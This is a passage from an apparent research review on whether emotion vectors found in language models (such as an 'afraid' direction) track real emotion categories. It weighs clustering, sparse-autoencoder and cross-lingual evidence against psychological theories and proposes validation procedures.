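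The joy, anger and fear families were the most stable in Gemma and also the closest matches to Claude's clusters. Of the emotions in either model's joy family, 83% are in both, compared with 68% for anger and 63% for fear. Claude's fear cluster also includes emotions that fall in a separate astonishment family in Gemma. The emotions that moved most between runs included "paranoid", "embarrassed" and "bored". "Infatuated" was the extreme case, because its only strong tie was to "aroused".

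This is reasonable evidence that "afraid" belongs with "panicked" rather than with "furious", but vocabulary could explain much of it. Families that Hollowell built from the embedding-table vectors agreed with the reported families at 0.48, not much below the 0.62 average for other runs at the later layer. The emotion words alone may even be enough. In *World Properties without World Models*, static vectors for just those words reproduced most of the evidence that researchers can decode emotion concepts from text.

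### An axis described as label-free

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, describes a "label-free" way to find a valence axis inside a model. The method averages the model's activity over about 50 short texts for each of nine categories, then finds the direction along which the nine averages vary most. In Llama 3 8B, scores along this direction separated positive from negative sentences in a standard sentiment dataset with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences.

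The recipe uses emotion labels, though not positive or negative ones. Each text was written for a named category, and the averaging groups the texts by category before the algorithm runs. Four of the categories are unpleasant (anger, disgust, fear and sadness), four are pleasant (amusement, joy, inspiration and tenderness), and one is neutral, so valence is very likely to be one of the largest differences between the averages.

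The recipe doesn't always find valence. When Radwan applied it to brain recordings from people watching emotional videos, the main direction put joy and fear on the same side, as a measure of arousal would, and separated pleasant from unpleasant videos no better than chance. Radwan therefore used valence labels to build the axis for that part of the study.

Removing the axis lowered the language models' accuracy at classifying sentiment by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. So the method finds valence with few labels, and "label-light" would describe it better than "label-free". It is little help with a name like "afraid", because the same recipe performed at or near chance in seven tests on concepts that are categories rather than matters of degree. A label-free version would run the same analysis on the 450 individual texts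 without first averaging them by emotion.

### Clustering 36,308 Reddit comments

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, clustered 36,308 individual comments from GoEmotions. Each comment had exactly one label, either one of 27 emotions or "neutral". They ran seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each comment, they recorded the activity at the last position of the prompt, then clustered these vectors without using the labels.

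Of all the cluster counts tried, from 2 to 35, two gave the highest silhouette score in all seven models. The two clusters mostly separated positive from negative comments. Matching each cluster to the side that fitted it better gave an accuracy of 78% to 84%, with positive and negative comments weighted equally. Neutral and ambiguous comments didn't divide as neatly. New seeds reproduced the two clusters fairly reliably, with an ARI of 0.69 to 0.99.

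A preference for two clusters doesn't rule out smaller groups inside them, as the six invented texts show. Comparing finer clusters with the finer labels is the better test, and they matched poorly. With 28 clusters for 28 labels, AMI peaked at 0.17 to 0.21, depending on the model, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

The mistakes followed a pattern, though. Two comments with the same label shared a cluster 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for comments with different labels from the same broad family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% for comments from different families. In every model, fear and nervousness were among the three pairs of labels, out of 378, most likely to share a cluster. Anger and disgust also shared clusters unusually often, although the dataset puts them in different families.

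Iyer and colleagues then trained linear probes on the same activity, this time with labels. They scored the probes by macro F1, which combines the share of a label's comments that a probe finds with the share of its choices that are right, and weights every label equally.

| Labels | Clusters needed to reach 95% of peak AMI | Probe's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 emotions plus neutral | 13 to 17 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
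| Six emotion families plus neutral | 3 to 6 | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Positive, negative, ambiguous, neutral | 2 to 4 | 0.62 to 0.65 |

The F1 scores rise partly because choosing among four labels is easier than choosing among 28. Still, 0.36 to 0.40 is well above the best score the models achieved when asked to pick from the full list themselves, 0.29. The activity therefore contains a good deal of information about specific emotions that the clusters miss. These probes had to choose among all the labels at once, so they don't show whether fear and nervousness can be separated.

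### The question in the prompt

This study isn't entirely label-free either. In the main prompt, the researchers asked the model to "identify the single emotion expressed in this text", and they took their readings just before it answered. Some of the clusters may therefore reflect the word the model was about to write.

Iyer and colleagues measured how much the emotion prompt mattered in the smallest Llama model. AMI for the 28 labels was 0.17 with the prompt and 0.11 with the comment alone. When they kept the prompt but averaged over the comment's own tokens, AMI fell to 0.05. Of their settings, this last one is closest to Anthropic's extraction method. They tested only one small model this way, and averaging may dilute the emotion in a comment where a single phrase expresses it. But even the modest agreement in the main results seems to depend on asking about emotion.

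Other choices could have made the clusters look worse than they should. More than a third of the comments were neutral, and only 39 expressed grief. If 28 clusters were equally large, each would hold about 1,300 comments, so k-means was unlikely to give grief its own cluster. The family pattern was also less consistent under agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. Depending on the model, the pattern was statistically significant in 10% to 80% of the settings tried. This check changed both the distance measure and the algorithm, so it doesn't show which was responsible.

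### People's categories overlap too

People don't sort the same comments into 28 clean groups, so an AMI of 0.2 is not damning. GoEmotions dropped emotions that annotators found hard to tell apart, and annotators still disagreed relatively often about nervousness. Its clustering of the human judgments also produced broader groups based on sentiment. Cowen and Keltner reported in 2017 that people's descriptions of their own feelings fell into 27 categories, but with continuous gradients between them.

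A category can also be real without being a separate cluster. People can tell red from orange, although there is no gap between them in the spectrum. Similarly, a model might represent fear as one region of a continuum that runs through nervousness and dread, and a vector pointing toward that region could still be correctly named "afraid". Weak clusters alone therefore don't refute a name, but they do remove one possible argument for it, that the model's activity divides into these emotions even when no labels are supplied.

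Researchers could find out how much human overlap explains by having two panels label the same texts. The AMI between the panels indicates how much agreement to expect. A score of 0.2 for a model's clusters is respectable if the panels agree at 0.3, but poor if they agree at 0.8. Iyer and colleagues could not make this comparison because they kept only the final label for each comment. They describe their result as a mismatch with the dataset's categories, not with human psychology.

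### What sparse autoencoders add

K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster. A sparse autoencoder, which is also trained without emotion labels, can activate many features on the same text. It could in principle learn one feature for fear and another for surprise, both active on a text about a burglar.

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, looked for such features in two Gemma models and one Llama model. They used 9,870 texts in which people had labelled their own emotions. They switched off individual features and measured how much this changed the model's score for each of six emotion words. Some features affected the scores for several emotions, while others mostly affected one.

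The feature counts give a rough estimate of how much the emotions share features. In Gemma 2 2B, 77 influential features came from the later layers, where features related to emotion appear. The six emotions' separate lists have 161 entries in total, so each feature is on about two lists on average. The ratio is almost the same in the other two models.

Disgust did especially badly. None of its influential features had a description that mentioned disgust. The descriptions referred to things like negative sentiment and emotional turmoil, and Shu and colleagues conclude that the model predicts disgust by combining related concepts. Their autoencoders had only about 16,000 or 32,000 features per layer, and a larger one might have learned a disgust feature. Even without one, the information was available. When the researchers trained multipliers to strengthen some influential features and weaken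 others, the F1 score for disgust in Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.28 to 0.68.

The study reintroduced emotion labels at several points after training the autoencoder. The prompt ended by asking which emotion the text implied. For each labelled emotion, the researchers kept the 5% of features with the highest average activity, and then the 5% of those with the largest effect on that emotion's word. This rule would produce a list of "disgust features" even if the model had none. A language model also wrote the descriptions. So the study shows which learned features a model uses when asked to choose among six emotions, but not that the features would fall into those six groups on their own.

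Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to testing that. They recorded which of about 65,000 features from Llama 3.3 70B were active in each text, and grouped texts that shared many active features. On tweets with human emotion labels, the clusters didn't match the labels, even though the researchers had tried keeping only features whose descriptions were relevant to the question. Clusters from ordinary text embeddings didn't match the labels either.

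One explanation, from Jiang and colleagues, is that autoencoders learn more features for some emotions than for others. If they learn many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, two sad tweets can look less alike than a sad tweet and a surprised one. The failure is therefore weak evidence against emotion categories in the model. Models trained specifically to recognise emotion did match the labels well, so the labels can't be just noise.

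The same method had worked well on 960 machine-written news paragraphs, where it separated positive from negative stories, but the researchers had specified the sentiment of those paragraphs in advance. Most emotion vectors also come from stories written to order, and good clusters in such stories may not carry over to ordinary writing. When Jiang and colleagues clustered film summaries using all the features, the clusters reflected how the summaries opened, for example with "The story of". An algorithm without labels picks up whatever varies most, which may not be emotion.

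### A procedure for testing the categories

A better test would start with texts that people wrote for their own reasons, such as letters, diaries and forum posts. Researchers should choose them by topic rather than emotion, so that a topic like moving house or waiting for exam results brings in frightened, angry, cheerful and indifferent writers. The model reads each text with no question attached. Researchers fix the layer and the tokens in advance, without checking which choice best matches emotion labels.

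Researchers should cluster the network's activity twice, once as it is and once after subtracting each topic's average. The subtraction keeps subject matter from dominating the clusters, but it can also remove real emotion. Most people waiting for medical results are worried, for example, so the average for that topic includes worry. Researchers should then run k-means for a range of *k* with at least 50 seeds, repeat the analysis on random halves of the texts, and try a second algorithm. They should save all the clusters before anyone labels a text.

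Two panels of readers then label the texts independently, and may give a text more than one emotion. To test fear, the researchers take equal numbers of texts that both panels consider mainly fearful and texts that both consider mainly angry. Two fearful texts should share a cluster more often than a fearful text and an angry text do. The difference should exceed both a margin set beforehand and the difference obtained by clustering the same texts by vocabulary alone.

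| Sign of failure | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The clusters match topic, length or source better than emotion | Something else dominates the activity, so the test says little about emotion either way |
| Only a pleasant and an unpleasant group survive new seeds | The model separates valence, which doesn't support the name "fear" |
| A fear cluster appears only for one seed, one *k* or one algorithm | The cluster may be a product of the analysis |
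| A fear cluster appears only when the prompt asks about emotion | The cluster may reflect the answer the model is preparing |
| Word counts produce the same fear cluster | Shared vocabulary is a sufficient explanation |
| Fearful texts share clusters with angry texts as often as with each other | The groups don't distinguish fear from anger |

Finding a fear cluster would still not validate a particular "afraid" vector, because the vector might not distinguish that cluster from the others. The researchers would need to score the clustered texts with the vector and check that the fear cluster scores highest. If the cluster is stable but the vector scores the angry texts just as high, the model has a category that fits the name, but the vector doesn't isolate it.

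## Comparing the categories across languages

An "afraid" vector computed from English stories might encode only English words such as "trembling" and "pounding". If researchers compute the vector again from Japanese texts that contain no English words and get nearly the same direction, English vocabulary alone can't explain the pattern.

This result would not rule out most of the rival explanations. Danger and racing hearts accompany fear in Japanese writing too, so two vectors for danger could agree as well as two vectors for fear. Even two vectors for vocabulary could agree, if the model has learned that *furueru* means "to tremble". Comparing languages mainly tests whether a category depends on how English divides up the emotions.

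### Transfer, alignment and independent taxonomies

Researchers can make the comparison in three increasingly demanding ways.

| Test | Procedure | How a vector could pass without a shared category |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Apply an English vector to text in another language, usually a translation | The translation keeps the plot and details of the English story |
| Alignment | Build a vector for each emotion separately in each language, then compare directions | The researchers translated one English list of emotions, so every language got the same categories |
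| Independent taxonomy | Derive categories within each language from native texts, without translated labels, then see whether they correspond | The model may treat other languages as if they were English |

Only the independent-taxonomy test can show that another language divides the emotions differently. Someone who asks Korean speakers for texts about "fear", "anger" and "sadness" will get three groups of texts, whether or not the speakers would have chosen those groups.

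The alignment test also needs a baseline, because a model's activity on any two texts tends to point in similar directions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* measured this with 20 neutral factual sentences. Their average cosine similarity was 0.69 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.99 in a small Gemma model. A similarity of 0.90 between English fear and Japanese fear could therefore mean very little. A more informative number is the gap between matched and mismatched emotions:

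$$A = \text{mean}_{e}\,\cos(u_e^{\text{EN}}, u_e^{\text{JA}}) - \text{mean}_{e \neq f}\,\cos(u_e^{\text{EN}}, u_f^{\text{JA}})$$

If the average similarity is 0.90 for matched emotions and 0.88 for mismatched ones, *A* is only 0.02, and English fear is about as close to Japanese anger as to Japanese fear. Averages of 0.45 and 0.05 are much better evidence, even though the matched average is lower, because they give an *A* of 0.40. Subtracting each language's average over all its emotions, as Anthropic does for English, removes much of the similarity unrelated to emotion.

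### Does an English pattern work elsewhere?

The transfer test usually relies on translation, which doesn't always preserve emotion. *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark of emotion understanding across cultures, cites a study in which roughly half of machine translations from English to Chinese failed to preserve the emotion adequately. It also cites studies in which emotion labels survived translation into Finnish, French, German, Hindi and Italian. When a vector fails on translated text, the cause may therefore be the translation rather than the vector.

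Results across languages also depend on the model. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) extracted a valence direction from emotion stories translated into Japanese, Arabic and Russian. With Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, the method sorted positive from negative sentences no better than chance, but with a much smaller multilingual model it did better than the English version. A failure in one model is therefore weak evidence that a category is specific to English.

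Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, avoided translation by using texts that people had written in their own languages. They had neutral English sentences rewritten to express different emotions, and found the directions along which a model's activity on these sentences varied most. They then tested the space defined by these directions on eight datasets with human emotion labels. The datasets included English posts and headlines, Spanish tweets, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian comments, and French texts for children.

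Classifiers working within the English-derived space were right 40% to 45% of the time on the non-English datasets, depending on the model, and 39% to 47% of the time on the English ones. Random guessing among the study's nine categories would be right about 11% of the time. The categories clearly carry over to some extent, and English has no consistent advantage.

The averages hide an odd failure on the Spanish tweets, where accuracy was exactly 11% in four of the five models. Accuracy was also 11% on English tweets from the same collection, so Spanish can't be the cause. The problem is probably the dataset or how the classifiers handled it. The study has no other Spanish dataset, so its only usable classifier evidence for Spanish comes from the fifth model, which scored 50%.

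*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look stronger. A function vector summarises what a model has picked up from a few worked examples, so that adding the vector can replace the examples. To make one, the researchers gave the model prompts containing five sentences with emotion labels. They averaged each selected attention head's output at the end of these prompts, then added the averages together. They did this separately in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

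With no examples, Qwen3-8B had a macro F1 score of 16.9 out of 100 at labelling emotions in German sentences. The German function vector raised the score to 41.9, and the English one raised it to 44.1. The vectors helped even more when the prompt also listed colours and countries as distractions. Given the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No,'" the model answered "yellow" without a function vector and "fear" with one.

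But each vector represents the whole task of labelling emotions, not a single emotion such as fear. The German prompts printed in the paper give the instructions and the possible answers in English. A vector from these prompts could largely encode the instruction "answer with one of these English words", which would be equally useful for Russian text. This could also explain why the five vectors are so similar, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen. Comparing them with vectors for an unrelated labelling task, such as sorting sentences by topic, would show how much of that similarity is specific to emotion.

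### Do separately built patterns line up?

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* built valence directions in English, Spanish and French. The cosine similarity was 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.46 between Spanish and French, but only 0.16 between English and French. Valence should be one of the easiest things to align, and each language had versions of the same stories, so the low English–French figure suggests either that extraction from a few texts is unreliable or that directions differ more between languages than the transfer results imply.

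Reichman and colleagues found much higher similarities. They averaged the model's activity over the texts for each emotion in each dataset and compared the result with the average for the same emotion in the synthetic English sentences. For non-English datasets, the mean cosine was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model. This tests alignment on native texts, but the means cover only matched emotions. Without the figures for mismatched pairs, such as Hindi fear against English anger or English joy, 0.94 could reflect how similar the model's activity is for all text.

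The paper uses one unemotional control, a set of maths word problems, for its measures of how well distances are preserved. On a measure called distortion, where 1 is ideal, the maths problems scored 29 in the tuned Llama model, while the emotion datasets with reported scores were between 0.5 and 1.04. On another measure, called stress, where lower is better, the maths problems scored 0.28, the German plays 0.29 and English news headlines 0.36. By this measure, the maths problems fit the emotion space at least as well as two sets of emotional texts.

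Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, went further in building each language's categories from its own speakers' word associations. They used a project in which volunteers see a word and give the first three words it brings to mind. For each of 26 emotions, in English and again in Chinese, they collected the words volunteers associated with the emotion's name. They kept up to ten of these, choosing those with sparse autoencoder features most similar to the name's, and added every feature active on any of these words to that emotion's set.

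The resulting sets are very broad. In Gemma 2 9B, the 26 English sets together contain 8,249 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, and the Chinese sets contain 7,947. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 4,000 features, so a large overlap would be weak evidence of shared emotion concepts.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model to test how well the shared features predict people's valence and arousal ratings for words. Features found in both languages' sets predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and better than features found in neither. A model trained on one language also worked on the other, though less well than on the language it was trained on. These results show transfer between the languages for valence and arousal in single words, but they don't show that the features for fear in English are also the features for fear in Chinese.

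Their maps of the 26 emotions can't settle this either. To reduce thousands of features to three dimensions, Wu and colleagues trained a network to preserve differences between the labelled categories, so the visible clusters are partly a product of the labels. The training didn't specify which categories should be neighbours, so the closeness of pleasant emotions to one another is somewhat better evidence. *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (2026), the journal version of the study, describes "a shared basis for cross-linguistic affective semantics". That description fits the results for valence and arousal better than those for individual emotions.

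| Study | Transfer | Alignment | Independent taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichman and colleagues | Yes, on native texts, with moderate accuracy | Partly, since mismatched emotions are missing | No, the categories come from existing labels |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, for ratings of valence and arousal | Separate construction, but no comparison emotion by emotion | No, they fixed 26 categories in advance |
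| Xue and colleagues | Yes, for the labelling task but not for any emotion | High similarity, but again for the task | No, the labels are the same in every language |

### How much do people agree?

Passing the independent-taxonomy test shouldn't require identical categories, because speakers of different languages don't have identical categories either. In the largest study of this, published in *Science* in 2019, Jackson and colleagues searched nearly 2,500 languages for words that cover two emotion concepts. A Persian word, for example, covers both grief and regret, while a word in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers both grief and anxiety. If many languages use one word for two concepts, their speakers probably consider the concepts similar.

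The patterns varied considerably between language families, and geographically closer families tended to have more similar patterns. But all the families distinguished emotions mainly by valence and arousal. A model that had learned human emotion concepts accurately should therefore show this shared structure across languages, along with differences between them.

In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025) asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate how similar pairs of emotions are, using 57 emotions and their translations. The two groups' ratings correlated 0.72. "Unhappiness" was closest to active emotions such as anger and exasperation in Korean, but to despair and hopelessness in English.

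The researchers then put the same questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in both languages. Each model's Korean answers correlated 0.88 with English speakers' ratings, but only 0.75 (GPT-4o) or 0.77 (Claude) with Korean speakers' ratings. The two models' Korean answers correlated 0.90 and 0.93 with their own English answers. On this task, the models' answers agreed across the two languages more than people's did, apparently because the models largely gave English speakers' answers in Korean.

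These are older models, and the study measured their answers rather than their internal activity. Some of the gap may also come from noise in the human ratings. On average, each pair of emotions received about 16 ratings from English speakers and 14 from Korean speakers. If an independent repeat of each group's ratings produced averages that correlated 0.9 with the originals, the true agreement between the groups would be 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.80, which is closer to the models' 0.90 and 0.93 but still below them.

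Even so, the results show why validation should not require full agreement across languages. A model that treats every Korean emotion word as a synonym for the nearest English one would score perfectly on agreement but misrepresent the Korean words. The target should be the level of agreement found among people, corrected for noise, with the model differing between languages in the same places that people do.

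Words with no counterpart in other languages are good tests of this, because a model can't get them right by treating them as English. *CULEMO* reports that Tahitian has no direct word for "sadness" and Amharic has no exact term for "surprise". Linguists call such missing words lexical gaps. Speakers may still feel the emotion, and they can usually describe it in a phrase.

Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models represent lexical gaps. They used models trained only on Korean and English, and a dataset of emotion adjectives in which 19 Korean words have no single-word English equivalent and 27 English words have no single-word Korean equivalent. They measured the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour in the other language. In at least 94% of the 4,000 analyses in each direction, words without an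 equivalent had more distant neighbours than words with one.

The 4,000 analyses reuse five models and the same small set of words, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Jung and colleagues had also selected the models and layers that best distinguished correct translations from incorrect ones. Still, a classifier using this distance separated the two kinds of words with an AUC of 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. So at least some models preserve differences between languages that were mostly missing from the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

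### Why one model's languages might agree

Agreement between languages inside a single model is weaker evidence than agreement between separate models, because the same parameters process every language. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in an older type of model. They embedded phrases such as "I feel joy" for 271 emotions in each language. For each emotion, they correlated its distances to the other emotions with the corresponding distances in English.

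| Compared with English | Separately trained models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The emotions are arranged much more similarly when the languages share a model. The multilingual model's arrangement of English emotions correlated 0.76 with that of an English-only model, while the same comparison for the other languages gave only 0.32 to 0.38. Sharing a model therefore seems to change the arrangement mostly for languages other than English. The table probably exaggerates the effect, because the separate models had different training data and some may have been worse. Still, it is a good reason not to treat agreement between languages within one model as two independent findings.

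A multilingual model can use partly different neurons for emotion in different languages. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) trained a multilingual model to recognise emotions in English, then looked at individual neurons while it read Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons responded in all four languages. About 35% responded in only one, including 111 neurons for Arabic and 13 for Slovenian. Shared neurons were more common for fear and joy than for love. Because the training used only English labels, some of the sharing may come from the training.

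Translated training text can also create agreement between languages. The model in Havaldar and colleagues' table learned from sources such as Wikipedia, which has articles on the same topics in many languages. Havaldar and colleagues also examined a version trained to give an English sentence and its translation the same vector. That training changed the arrangement of English emotions least. The correlation between the arrangements before and after was 0.48 for English, 0.33 for Japanese, 0.28 for Spanish and 0.10 for Chinese. Current chatbots also learn from translations, but they aren't trained to match them so directly. Measuring how translated text affects their emotion vectors would require training otherwise identical models with and without it.

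The most serious problem for validating a name is that a model might work through English internally. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues found that when Llama 2 models worked in other languages, their middle layers often favoured the English version of the next word before later layers switched to the right language. They suggested that the models' concepts lie closer to English than to other languages, which need not mean the models literally translate. But if a model did turn Korean text into something like English words, an "afraid" vector that encoded only the English word would work on Korean too.

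Some evidence suggests that emotion vectors aren't limited to English. When *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* steered Qwen models with emotion vectors, Chinese words with matching meanings appeared in the output. This rules out vectors that affect only English output, but the model could still use an English-like step before it produces the Chinese words.

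Researchers could test directly whether a model's response to frightening Korean text depends on something close to the English word "afraid". They would remove the direction that most promotes that word at an early layer while the model reads the text, then measure the "afraid" score at a later layer. If the score falls much further than when they remove the direction for an unrelated English word, the response depends at least partly on something close to "afraid". They should run the same test on English text, because the direction may also carry part of the emotion concept in any language.

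### A design with native categories

A study of the name "afraid" could use English, Korean and Arabic, which belong to unrelated language families. Researchers would gather untranslated texts by native speakers, choosing them by topic as in the clustering procedure and leaving out any that contain emotion words. Other native speakers would then sort the texts in their own language into as many groups as they liked, and name the groups afterwards. They wouldn't see an English list of emotion names or the categories from the other languages.

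For each group, the researchers would average the model's activity over its texts and subtract the average for that language. They would then pair the English and Korean groups to maximize total cosine similarity, and save the result. Bilingual readers who haven't seen this pairing would read the texts and make their own, leaving a group unpaired if they wish. The model's score would be how closely its pairs match the readers' pairs, and it would pass only if it did better than word counts converted with a bilingual dictionary. Finally, the researchers would check whether the existing English "afraid" vector scores highest on the Korean and Arabic groups that the readers paired with English fear.

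The researchers also need to know whether the model differs between languages in the right places. Suppose $s(e,f)$ is how similar two emotions are, according to either people's ratings or the model's vectors. For every pair of emotions with clear translations, they would calculate

$$D(e,f) = s_{\text{KO}}(e,f) - s_{\text{EN}}(e,f)$$

once for people and once for the model, after putting the similarities on a common scale. If the model has learned how Korean differs from English, the two sets of differences should correlate. For instance, unhappiness and anger should be closer together in Korean in both sets. A model that treats Korean as English would have differences near zero, or differences unrelated to people's.

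Finally, the study should include at least one term that is hard to translate. One candidate is the Korean *dapdaphada*, which Schmidt-Atzert and Park studied in 1999. It means roughly a stifled, pent-up feeling of being unable to act or get through to someone. Its vector should score high on new Korean texts that native speakers describe with the word. The vector may partly resemble the English vectors for frustration and anxiety, but it should match each of them less closely than the vectors for ordinary translation pairs match each other.

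| Result | What it would mean for the name "afraid" |
|---|---|
| The vector picks out the fear groups in all three languages, and separately trained models for each language pair the groups in the same way | Strong evidence that the category doesn't depend on English |
| The pairing works only inside one multilingual model | Weak support, since shared parameters or an English-like step could explain it |
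| The vector scores as high on Korean anger as on Korean fear | Evidence against the name as a label for fear across languages |
| Korean speakers divide fear into two groups, and the vector picks out only one | The name may suit the English category, but it is too broad for Korean |
| *Dapdaphada* matches "frustrated" as closely as an ordinary translation would | The model probably flattens differences, so its agreement on fear counts for less |
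| Dictionary-converted word counts do just as well | Vocabulary is a sufficient explanation |

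## Comparing with psychological models under a plan fixed in advance

Even if a category of fear holds up in several languages, a model could represent fear as a position on a few broad scales, as a category of its own, or as a combination of judgments about what is happening. Psychologists have long debated the same options for people, and researchers can test emotion vectors against their theories. So far, most studies have compared vectors with only the circumplex, which is poor at separating fear from anger.

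### What the theories predict

Psychologists developed these theories for people, so any prediction about a network's activity is a translation that a theory's supporters might not accept.

If Russell's circumplex describes a model's emotion vectors, the largest differences among them should follow valence and arousal, and the emotions should spread around a ring. Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions has six categories (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) that he considered biological and common to all cultures. On this view, fear should have its own pattern, and both fear of a burglar and fear of humiliation should produce it. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner's account has many more categories, with gradients between them, so a text that readers find half anxious and half frightened should score between anxiety and fear.

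Appraisal theory explains emotions by how a person judges a situation. People feel anger when they judge that someone else is to blame, and fear when they judge that the outcome is uncertain and they have little control over it. A model that works this way should have directions for blame, certainty and control, and altering one of these directions should change which emotion the model attributes to a character.

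Barrett disputes that fear has a consistent signature in the brain. Her theory of constructed emotion predicts the least order of the models, because instances of fear should vary widely with context. A vector built from one kind of fear might therefore not respond to another.

These predictions overlap, so finding that valence and arousal are a network's two largest axes rules out very little. The network could still have separate categories, or directions for blame and control.

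### Why a good match can't tell fear from anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, so they lie close together on the circumplex. Suppose a researcher accidentally swapped the labels of the "afraid" and "angry" vectors. If *x* is an emotion's position on one of the model's axes and *y* is its human rating, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the swap changes the correlation between them by

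$$\Delta r = -\frac{(x_{\text{fear}} - x_{\text{anger}})(y_{\text{fear}} - y_{\text{anger}})}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of emotions. Say the two vectors are a full standard deviation apart on the model's axis, but people's ratings of the two emotions differ by only 0.2. With 45 emotions, the correlation falls by 1 × 0.2 / 45, or about 0.004. A study with the labels the wrong way round would report almost the same result as one with the right labels.

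The psychologist Albert Mehrabian used a third scale, dominance, that does separate fear from anger. Anger goes with feeling in control of one's surroundings, and fear with feeling controlled by them. Barrett and Russell (1999) argue in *The Structure of Current Affect* that two dimensions are enough to describe affect, and that dominance can be treated as a cognitive interpretation. But even on their view, the difference between fear and anger lies outside the circumplex, so a match with the circumplex would be no evidence for the name "fear".

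The difference between anger and fear matters for predicting behaviour, because a monitor that confused them would predict a shift in risk-taking in the wrong direction. In human studies with known odds, anger tends to increase risk-taking while fear shifts people toward safe choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found the same pattern in language models. Inducing fear through the prompt nearly eliminated gambling, while inducing anger increased it even when the gamble was worse on average than the safe option.

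### What 45 ratings can show

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's vectors with ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. Across the 45 emotions found in both sets, the first principal component of the vectors correlated 0.81 with valence, and the second correlated 0.66 with arousal.

With so few emotions, the margins of error are wide. The usual way to calculate them is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped:

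$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{42}} \approx 0.154$$

For valence, *z* is 1.127. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.825 to 1.429, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.89. For arousal, *z* is 0.793 and the interval is about 0.45 to 0.80. These intervals are rough because the formula assumes that the 45 emotions are a random sample, when they are the words that two research teams happened to share.

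The valence result is still solid. The lower limit of its interval is well above the roughly 0.48 reached by Gemma's embedding table, although that figure comes from a different model. Hollowell's figures for the base version of Gemma 2 27B, 0.72 and 0.67, both fall inside Claude's intervals.

The evidence for an arousal axis is weaker than its correlation suggests. In Claude, arousal was a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) likewise found valence on the first component, with a correlation of up to 0.89, but arousal spread over several others. In Gemma 2 27B, arousal appeared as a separate axis only in later layers and with all 171 emotions included. Hollowell therefore did not count it as replicated, even though its correlation of 0.67 was slightly above Anthropic's figure.

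These comparisons also leave out dominance, although the 1977 study measured it. Adding it would take almost no extra work and would show whether any axis in the model puts fear and anger on opposite sides, as people do.

### Different stories, different settings

Van der Ben and colleagues studied two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. For each, the table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer, broken down by which model wrote the stories.

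| | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Valence in Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Valence in Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Arousal in Apertus-8B | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Arousal in Gemma-4-E4B | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Changing which model wrote the stories hardly affected the valence correlation but multiplied the arousal correlation by about two or more in both models. Apertus-8B also did better on Gemma's stories, so the cause can't be that each model does best on its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily signs of arousal, but they haven't checked this. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vectors extracted from images, where agreement on valence is steady and agreement on arousal depends more on the source of the images.

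The best layer also differs between models. In Apertus-8B, the valence correlation is near zero for the first half of the network and passes 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaks in the first 40% of the layers. With Apertus's stories, it then drops to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovers only to about 0.20 at the end. Testing only the layer two-thirds of the way through, as Anthropic did, would have shown a strong valence axis in Apertus and almost none in Gemma.

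Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured how much such choices matter. For each model, Jeong calculated how similar every pair of 21 emotion vectors was, then checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order across models. When Jeong used the same extraction method for every model, the rankings for models from five established architectures matched closely, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92.

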